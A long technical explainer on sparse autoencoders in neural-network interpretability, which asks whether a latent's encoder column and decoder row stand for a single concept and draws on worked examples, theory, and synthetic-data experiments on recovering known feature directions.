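# Do the encoder columns and decoder rows of a sparse autoencoder stand for single concepts?

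## What a sparse autoencoder computes and what its columns and rows are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. An activation vector is the list of numbers the larger network holds at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one patch of an image. The SAE takes in this vector and outputs an approximate copy, built by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks value SAEs because many of these directions seem to match things a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

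Each unit of an SAE has an encoder column, which determines when the unit switches on, and a decoder row, which is what the unit adds to the copy of the input. Researchers commonly interpret the pair as standing for a single concept. Whether that interpretation is right is a separate question from whether the copy is accurate, and it is harder to answer.

### The trouble with neurons

The obvious place to look for concepts is the single neuron, i.e. one entry of the activation vector. Often this goes badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is polysemantic: it responds to several unrelated concepts, so knowing that it is active tells you rather little. (Researchers still dispute how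 polysemantic most neurons really are.)

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, a reading along another feature's direction picks up a little of it. If each feature is rare, two are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can remove the small false readings. On this hypothesis, a neuron is one axis of the space, and many feature directions have a component along it.

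In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

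That is a toy example, though, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because perpendicular feature directions also produce them when rotated away from the neuron axes (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

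Bricken and colleagues give another counterexample, in which a network has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the network predicts the right token for that feature and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

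### The computation

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly right anyway. Then each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the job is to find the list. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and the list a dictionary. An SAE attempts it with one hidden layer. Write the activation vector x as a row of d numbers, and let the SAE have m hidden units, with m usually much larger than d. Then

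z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a d-by-m matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. Each hidden unit is a latent, and the number z_i is how strongly latent i fires. The second line is the decoder, which turns the m numbers back into a vector of length d. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large pile of activation vectors (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues):

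‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second charges for using many latents, and λ sets the rate.

Researchers mostly choose among three versions of σ:

- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied to language models up to GPT-4, keeps the k largest numbers and zeroes the others.
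- JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold that training sets separately for each latent.

The sparsity penalty depends on the activation function. Ideally it would be the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for ordinary training. ReLU SAEs therefore usually penalize the sum of the z_i, which is called the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues note that this penalty pulls every positive z_i towards zero, including those that ought to be large. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every z_i and doubling the decoder weights. To prevent this, designers fix the length of each latent's decoder vector at 1 or multiply each z_i by that length in the penalty. TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents directly and need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs can penalize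 the count itself by using an approximate gradient.

Some dictionary learning methods are more powerful than a single matrix multiplication. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly for speed and partly because they worried that these methods might be "too strong", meaning that they could extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one layer of the network whose activations it encodes.

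Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The largest had about 34 million latents. Two numbers usually describe such an SAE: L0, the average number of latents active on one input, and explained variance, the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE's copy captures. Here L0 was under 300 and explained variance was at least 65%. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

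The training objective contains no term for concepts or for what the network goes on to do with the activation vector. An SAE can score well on this objective and still be useless. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per input. It could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by having a separate latent for each, but nobody would learn anything from it.

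### Which vectors belong to a latent

With x written as a row, entry i of x·W_enc is the dot product of x with column i of W_enc. The decoder line, written out, is

x̂ = b_dec + z_1·(row 1 of W_dec) + z_2·(row 2 of W_dec) + … + z_m·(row m of W_dec)

Latent i corresponds to column i of W_enc, entry i of b_enc, and row i of W_dec. The encoder column and its bias determine whether the latent fires and how strongly. The latent then adds its decoder row, scaled by z_i, to the reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls these two vectors the "detector" and "writer" directions. The dictionary is the full set of decoder rows.

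Papers differ in what they call rows and columns. Many write x as a column, which transposes both matrices without changing the numbers in them, so an encoder column becomes an encoder row and a decoder row becomes a decoder column. Templeton and colleagues use that convention, and so do Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses the term "decoder rows", as this report does.

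Some SAEs subtract b_dec from x before encoding. This second variation is also harmless, because it is equivalent to changing the encoder bias: (x − b_dec)·W_enc + b_enc = x·W_enc + (b_enc − b_dec·W_enc).

### A pass by hand

Take a made-up network with two dimensions and three features: "written in French", with direction (1, 0); "legal language", with direction (−0.6, 0.8); and "computer code", with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Three directions in two dimensions is superposition. Now suppose an SAE with three latents has found exactly these directions, so that they are its decoder rows. Let each encoder column hold the same two numbers as its decoder row, and set all biases to zero. W_enc then has (1, −0.6, −0.6) as its top line and (0, 0.8, −0.8) as its bottom line. With ReLU, four inputs go through like this:

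| Input text | x | x·W_enc | z | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1.2, −1.2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Legal at strength 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) | (−1.2, 2, −0.56) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| French at 2, legal at 2 | (0.8, 1.6) | (0.8, 0.8, −1.76) | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.32, 0.64) |
| French at 2, legal at 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | (1.4, −0.2, −1.48) | (1.4, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0) |

When only one feature is present, its latent activates at the right strength, ReLU sets the other two latents' negative readings to zero, and the autoencoder reconstructs the input exactly.

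The SAE handles French legal text less well. In the third line the right two latents fire, but at 0.8 instead of 2. Their directions point partly against each other, so each reading loses 0.6 × 2. Latent 1 adds 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0), latent 2 adds 0.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.64), and the sum falls well short of x. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 would have set both latents to zero. In the last line the legal feature is weaker and the interference outweighs it, so latent 2 does not fire even though the text is legal. An encoder column of (0, 1.25) would have given the correct value, 1, and in trained SAEs a latent's encoder column and decoder row do differ.

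Over these four inputs L0 is 1.25 and explained variance is about 76%.

### What monosemantic means

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, meaning a property that a person can name and test for. Checking this requires two rates. Specificity (called precision elsewhere in machine learning) is how often the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity (recall) is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. In the table, latent 2 fires twice, both times on legal text, so its specificity is 100%. Three of the texts are legal, so its sensitivity is two in three.

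Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity than on sensitivity. That makes sense for ruling out polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text fails on specificity. Low sensitivity is a different defect, in which the latent doesn't activate on some of the inputs its label describes.

A latent's specificity and sensitivity both depend on which concept you measure it against. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". It has good specificity but poor sensitivity for the concept "the word stop", and does well on both for "stop after a negation". The rates also depend on how active a latent must be to count as firing. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active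 at all, but the figure ranged from 25% where it fired most weakly to 98% where it fired most strongly. The latent also missed several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and a second Arabic latent fired in exactly those places.

Latents, features and concepts are different things. A latent is a part of the SAE that anyone with the weights can inspect. A feature is a part of the network's own representation, whether or not any latent matches it. A concept is something in a person's vocabulary. Early papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues, use "feature" for both latents and features, which makes it easy to assume that the two match when that is what needs to be shown. Lieberum and colleagues adopted "latent" to avoid this, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) makes the same distinction.

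Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining them as human-understandable properties of the input, but were reluctant to because a network might have learned a real regularity that people don't yet understand. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

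### Five claims in one

To say that a latent's encoder column and decoder row stand for a concept is really to say five things:

1. Activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, and each direction is a concept.
2. Training recovers those directions as decoder rows.
3. The encoder column detects the same concept that the decoder row writes.
4. The latent fires on that concept, only on it, and whenever it is present.
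5. The network uses the direction in that sense.

The first claim is a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish it from a weaker form, in which only some concepts are represented this way. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) expresses the strong form as an equation in which the representation of an input equals a fixed matrix times a list of non-negative numbers, at most K of which are nonzero. The equation doesn't mention concepts, so the second half of the first claim is an addition to it. That half could fail by itself if the directions were real but meant nothing a person could name.

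Claim 2 doesn't follow from claim 1, as the infinitely wide SAE shows. It copies perfectly whatever the true directions are.

Claim 3 requires the feature to be readable as well as present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats these as separate parts of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents features linearly and that a linear readout can recover them. The hand-worked SAE misread French legal text even though every decoder row was correct.

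That misreading violated the "whenever" half of claim 4. Claim 4 can also hold while claim 5 fails. Training uses only the activation vectors, so, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, a latent could in principle track a pattern in the text that plays no part in what the network does. Claim 5 is also a fair test because training did not optimise for it.

Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence about latents, which bear on different claims. Experiments on synthetic data with known directions bear on claim 2, as does retraining the same SAE from another random start. Comparing each latent's two vectors bears on claim 3. Ratings of the text on which a latent fires can test the "only" in claim 4, but testing the "whenever" requires labelled data. Testing claim 5 requires setting a latent to zero (ablation) or adding its decoder row to the activations (steering), then observing what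 the network does. Evidence that some concepts do not lie along a single direction would count against claim 1.

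## Theory and synthetic data on recovering known directions

Nobody can check an SAE's decoder rows against a language model's true feature directions, because those directions are unknown. Researchers therefore study data that are sparse sums of fixed directions by construction. Some prove theorems about such data, while others generate it, train SAEs on it, and check whether the SAEs recover the directions. In both cases, researchers assume the linear structure and examine whether training finds the right directions.

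### When a sparse sum has only one solution

Even if you know the correct dictionary, there can be several answers to which features are active in a given vector. Take the three directions from the made-up network earlier: French (1, 0), legal (−0.6, 0.8) and code (−0.6, −0.8). The vector (0.8, 1.6) came from French at 2 plus legal at 2, but French at −0.4 plus code at −2 gives the same vector, and so does legal at 1/3 plus code at −5/3. Only the ban on negative strengths rules out the two wrong answers.

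A vector has at most one code with k or fewer active features if the dictionary's spark is above 2k. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with all weights nonzero equals zero. If two different codes with at most k active features gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equal to zero, which a spark above 2k rules out. In the example the spark is 3, which is enough for one active feature but not for two. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exactly k active latents and zero reconstruction error must have a spark above 2k, so its latents are unique up to order and scale. However, SAEs on real activations never reach zero error, and computing the spark of a large dictionary is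 intractable.

Once the copy is only approximate, independence isn't enough, because nearly dependent directions can produce nearly the same vector. The usual replacement is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖z·W_dec‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ and every code z with at most k active entries. Roughly, any k directions from the dictionary must be close to perpendicular. Checking this for every combination is hopeless, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require it only for sets of latents that actually fire, pooled over two inputs at a time. They then prove that two separately trained SAEs must have nearly the same decoder rows and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign, if both meet these conditions:

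- The reconstruction error is low on essentially every input.
- The latents that fire, pooled over any two inputs, are close to perpendicular.
- Latents occur in varied enough combinations that no two always fire together.
- The strengths of the active latents vary freely enough.

The theorem is about agreement between SAEs, and two SAEs could agree and both be wrong. But if the activations were sparse sums over a dictionary that met the same conditions, the true directions and their strengths would count as one of the two SAEs, so a trained SAE would have to be close to them.

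Low error and sparsity can therefore guarantee the right answer, but only under demanding conditions. Nelson and colleagues also prove that for some dictionaries the directions don't determine the codes, because for any encoder there is another that is just as accurate but activates different latents. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) points out that older theorems on learning a dictionary from data typically assume that features fire independently and that their directions overlap little. Features of language surely don't fire independently, since a text about France, for example, is more likely than most to mention Paris.

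### Shrinking and vanishing

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed how a simplified SAE represents superposed features. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and each latent's encoder column equals its decoder row. The features fire independently and equally often, and their directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. Under these assumptions, they derive a closed-form solution in which the decoder rows are exactly the true directions, but the recovered feature strengths are still wrong.

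In their example of shrinking, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the second and third partly cancel and the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The latents fire at 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which means the strongest feature has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2. In their example of vanishing, three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, with directions 120° apart in a plane. The latents fire at 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features disappear.

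No encoder could have avoided the shrinking, because the original strengths can't be recovered from the activation vector. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 along opposite directions give the same vector as strengths of 0.2 and 0.

The theorem also covers too many widths, because it includes every SAE with at least as many latents as features. A ReLU SAE with no sparsity penalty and two latents per dimension can reconstruct every vector perfectly by using the neuron axes and their negatives as decoder rows. In the 120° example, four such latents give zero error, but the three true directions plus a spare latent do not. Low error alone therefore doesn't favour the true directions, and something else, such as a limit on the number of active latents, has to rule out the axes.

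Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where features are so rare that two almost never fire together and interfere with each other. For ReLU, the proof requires every pair of feature directions to have a dot product of zero or less. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, but SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. The proofs suggest that TopK and JumpReLU allow some positive dot products. In a test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the average number of true features that activated a given latent fell as the features became sparser, as the theory predicts.

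Their proposed remedy is to multiply the SAE's error in each input dimension by a weight before squaring it, with smaller weights for dimensions that mix more features. The mixing can't be observed in practice, so they use a dimension's variance as a proxy for how monosemantic it is. On synthetic data with fairly common features, the reweighted SAE estimated the true feature strengths more accurately at about the same reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, its automated interpretability scores averaged 3.8 points higher across the model's 12 layers. Those scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent fires, so they don't measure whether the decoder rows moved towards the true directions.

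### The amortisation gap

The 120° example also shows that an SAE with the right dictionary can still lose part of an activation vector. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the vector exactly, using only two features, but the encoder returned 0.3, 0 and 0.

Finding the best sparse code means solving a small optimisation problem for each input. An SAE instead applies one learned function to every input, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse this function's codes are than the best available ones. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap cannot be zero for an encoder made of one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, if two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions. This holds even when exact recovery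 is possible in principle. The gap arises because x·W_enc has one entry per latent but can vary in only as many independent directions as x has dimensions. ReLU then acts on each entry separately, so it cannot subtract what another active feature contributed.

O'Neill and Klindt measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active. Their score was the average correlation between true and inferred feature strengths, after matching latents to features. With the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder. Optimising the strengths separately for each input, starting from the SAE's answer, did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding, which optimises the strengths for every input during training, beat the SAE by over 10% on strengths and about 10% on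 directions. A weak encoder can therefore make the decoder rows less accurate, as well as the strengths. O'Neill and Klindt acknowledge that part of the difference may be due to shrinkage from the L1 penalty in their SAEs.

Nelson and colleagues found a larger effect with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, 40 of them active, and strengths that could be positive or negative. They repeatedly trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and compared the runs. Ordinary TopK SAEs agreed poorly across runs, with an average cosine of 0.61 between matched decoder rows, because a TopK latent can only add its decoder row, not subtract it, so each true direction needed two latents. When they let latents have negative strengths, the average cosine rose to 0.94.

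The codes agreed less closely: for a typical pair of these SAEs, the latents active in both made up only 49% of those active in either. Finding the codes with a slower search algorithm, using the same dictionaries, raised this to 91%. Replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one and retraining raised it to 99.7% and gave an almost perfect reconstruction.

The five-step encoder also gave the lowest error on real activations from Pythia-160M, but its agreement on active latents was slightly lower than ordinary TopK's (37.5% against 39.8%). Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. Another possible reason is that the real activations aren't the same kind of sparse sum as the synthetic data.

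Bricken and colleagues worried that a method could be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself can't access. Better encoders raise this worry again. O'Neill and Klindt tried an encoder with a hidden layer on GPT-2 and found its latents about as interpretable as an SAE's, by automated scoring. That is reassuring about interpretability, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself can access what the latents represent.

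### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more crowded test. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and built each input from about 20 of them, with positive strengths scattered around 1. Features fired independently, with equal probabilities in one version and long-tailed probabilities in the other, ranging from about 6% down to about 3 in a million. The long tail is closer to what researchers see in trained SAEs. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the approximate number active in each input.

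The team tried four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents and must reconstruct the input from each group alone. The researchers looked for the decoder row with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction.

When the true directions were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of them. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a BatchTopK decoder row with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

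An SAE can explain two thirds of the variance with the wrong directions because there are so many directions in so few dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, and subtracting the matching component removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves only about 8%. A greedy search with that many steps could therefore explain around 90% of the variance using 3,200 directions unrelated to the true ones.

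TopK's success is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on the number of active features for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the limit usually doesn't match the true number. If 3,200 features fire independently and 20 are active on average, exactly 20 are active on fewer than one input in ten. TopK's success also shows that the data determined the answer well enough to recover it, so ambiguity in the data can't explain the other three designs' poor results.

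With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. These percentages count a feature that fires on 6% of inputs the same as one that fires three times in a million. In the researchers' distribution, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Weighted by firings, then, TopK recovered almost everything and the other designs about half. But a high score on that measure doesn't help someone looking for a rare feature, such as a model's representation of a particular dangerous chemical.

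### Does the result carry over to real SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 directions per dimension because SAEs on real models often have that ratio. Their SAE for Gemma-2-2B, for example, has 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. But crowding also depends on how many features are active at once, and that number differs between the synthetic data and the Gemma SAE.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, provides a rule of thumb. O'Neill and Klindt give it as M > O(K log(N/K)), where M is the number of dimensions needed to recover K active features out of N. The table applies this rule with natural logarithms, using k for the number of active features and m for the number of directions. The last column roughly estimates interference. If the directions are random and every active feature has strength 1, the active features together disturb the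 reading of any other feature by about √(k/d), where d is the number of dimensions.

| Setup | Dimensions d | Directions m | Active k | k·ln(m/k) | √(k/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, synthetic | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 101.5 | 0.45 |
| Nelson and colleagues, synthetic | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 185 | 0.23 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B SAE | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 981 | 0.26 |

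The 100-dimensional test is right at the limit set by the rule, while the Gemma SAE is at less than half of its limit. If an encoder's columns were exactly the true directions, around 40 absent features in the 100-dimensional setup would by chance give a reading of at least 1, which is twice the number of features present. With the Gemma numbers, five or six absent features would do so, compared with 160 present. The synthetic task is therefore much harder for a one-step encoder, so we can't conclude that a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma finds only one true direction in a thousand.

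The rule has serious limits. It omits a constant, and if that constant were 2, the Gemma SAE would need 1,962 of its 2,304 dimensions and the synthetic setup would need twice as many as it has. The rule also assumes the restricted isometry property. It covers recovering codes from a known dictionary, whereas an SAE must learn the dictionary, and TopK's 99.9% shows that the directions can be recoverable even when the setup has only about as many dimensions as the rule requires. Most importantly, the Gemma figures describe the SAE, not the model. If Gemma had ten million features with 220 active at a time, the rule would require about 2,360 dimensions, more than the model's width.

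The greedy calculation carries over to realistic sizes better than the rule of thumb. It gives an explained variance of about 70% for 160 out of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, assuming activations are spread evenly in all directions, which real ones are not. So high explained variance is weak evidence at these sizes too that the decoder rows stand for single concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. On Gemma activations, TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

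### Feature hedging

That experiment used independent features for simplicity. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied how correlation between features affects an SAE that has fewer latents than there are features. They began with the smallest case, two perpendicular features and an SAE with one latent.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with one latent on synthetic data containing two features, which we can call "music" and "opera". Music fires on 25% of inputs, and opera fires on a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally, the latent would follow music and ignore opera. Instead, it mixed the two. In both its encoder column and its decoder row, the opera component was about a quarter the size of the music component. The researchers call this feature hedging.

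A short calculation shows why it happens. Let the latent's direction lean away from music towards opera by an angle θ, and let the latent read and write along that same direction. Music occurs alone with probability 0.2 and together with opera with probability 0.05, so the average squared error is

0.2·sin²θ + 0.05·(1 − sin 2θ)

The reconstruction error is 0.05 at θ = 0, the correct answer. It reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13°, where tan 2θ = 0.5, so the mixture reconstructs better than the correct answer does. The tangent of that angle is 0.24, which matches the quarter that Chanin and colleagues observed.

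With independent features, the latent matched one feature, and the decoder bias absorbed some of the other. With anti-correlated features, the latent also contained a negative component of the other feature. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing in one case of mild positive correlation but had no effect on hierarchical or anti-correlated features. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE enough latents for all the features, it recovered merely correlated features without mixing.

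Real SAEs probably have too few latents to represent every feature. This can lead to hedging, where a decoder row contains pieces of features that have no latent of their own. To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. For comparison, they trained a copy without the additions on the same text. If the old decoder rows had contained pieces of the newly represented features, those pieces should move into the new latents, and the old rows should shift along the new latents' directions by more than chance. The old rows did so at every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but the shift was much larger in narrow SAEs, especially at 4,096 latents and below.

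Wider SAEs show less feature hedging but more feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on inputs where a more specific latent activates in its place.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even an SAE with enough latents can learn the wrong directions if too few of them may fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy dataset of five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average and one correlated with all the others. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. When they lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the correlated feature. Reversing the correlation made these components negative. They suggest that in a language model, the latent for "French poetry" could contain a nonsensical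 negative component of "Harry Potter".

A larger version had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again recovered every direction. At 18 it mixed some directions but got many right, and at 5 it damaged every latent. Training caused this damage because it lowered the squared error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will move away from it wherever training starts. SAEs that began with too low an L0 and moved gradually to the right one stayed partly wrong, while those that began too high recovered.

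This undermines the common practice of comparing SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower curve. A training method that found the true directions would do worse in that comparison at every L0 below the true one.

BatchTopK also failed in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, where L0 was correct and the features were independent, because 3,200 directions shared 100 dimensions. Here the 50 directions were perpendicular, and BatchTopK failed because the features were correlated. Language models presumably have both correlated features and more feature directions than dimensions.

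Nobody knows the true L0 for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso noticed that mixing makes decoder rows more similar to one another, and in their toy data the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen with the help of this measure also gave the best results at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and a correct L0 exists only if activations are sums of a definite set of features.

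### SynthSAEBench and the step to real networks

Most of these experiments isolate one difficulty at a time. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines several in a standard synthetic dataset with correlated features, hierarchies of general and specific features, and superposition. SAEs trained on it had problems also seen in SAEs trained on language models. Those that reconstructed well didn't necessarily have good latents, latents detected known features poorly, and changing L0 traded specificity against sensitivity. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 features and SAEs of the recommended 4,096 latents. Three quarters of the features therefore have no latent of their own, the condition that produces hedging.

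Korznikov and colleagues reran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, measuring the average cosine between each true direction and its nearest decoder row:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Average cosine, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Average cosine, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
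| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK again performed best, so its lead doesn't depend on the features being independent. Explained variance is high throughout, but it is a poor measure of the absolute level of recovery. A BatchTopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE can both explain about four fifths of the variance or more with average cosines below 0.5.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that a design that fails on data where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that more realistic data would only make their test harder. Both arguments assume that the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other respects, which is uncertain. The 100-dimensional test, for example, was more crowded than Gemma seems to be. Costa and Tolooshams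 add that the interference between two features depends on how often and how strongly they fire together, as well as on the angle between them. A trained network could therefore let the directions of two features overlap without interference if the features never fire together, whereas random directions are assigned regardless of which features fire together.

Success on synthetic data is even harder to transfer to real networks. Recovering every planted direction shows that a design works when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, with the frequencies, correlations and angles the experimenter chose. Nobody has measured these properties in a real network, because that would require knowing the true features. The planted directions also have no meaning, so recovering them isn't evidence that a network's directions match concepts.

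How well an SAE recovers known directions also depends on how the space is scaled. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, planted 16 directions in 8 dimensions and then stretched the space, by 100 times as much along the most stretched direction as along the least. The stretch is reversible and loses no information, but it makes squared error count mistakes along the most stretched direction 10,000 times as heavily as those along the least. SAEs trained on the stretched data reached an average cosine of 0.50 with the planted directions, against 0.84 for SAEs trained after the stretch was undone. When the researchers instead planted the directions in the stretched space, removing the stretch lowered the average cosine from 0.84 to 0.48. In both cases SAEs did better in the space where the directions were planted, but a real network has no planted space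 to show which scaling to use.

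## How the encoder column and decoder row of one latent differ

The experiments on synthetic data mostly scored decoder rows. But the encoder column, with its bias, determines when a latent fires, and researchers usually label a latent from the text on which it fires. They then apply the label to the decoder row too, which works only if the column detects the same concept that the row writes. In trained SAEs the two vectors point in clearly different directions. This is mostly compatible with the single-concept interpretation, because a good detector for a feature often has to point in a different direction from the feature itself.

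### Detecting a feature and representing it

Suppose a network represents "wine" with the direction d1 = (1, 0) and "beer" with d2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If the wine latent's encoder column is d1, the latent's reading is 0.6 on text that is only about beer. The column (1, −0.75) avoids this because its dot product is 1 with d1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with d2. On text about both drinks, the activation vector is d1 + d2 = (1.6, 0.8). The wine reading is then 1.6 if the column is d1, and the correct 1 if it is (1, −0.75).

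The decoder row should still be d1, or (1, 0), because it has to reconstruct what wine contributed to the activation vector. If the row were (1, −0.75) instead, the SAE would get the second dimension wrong on every text about wine.

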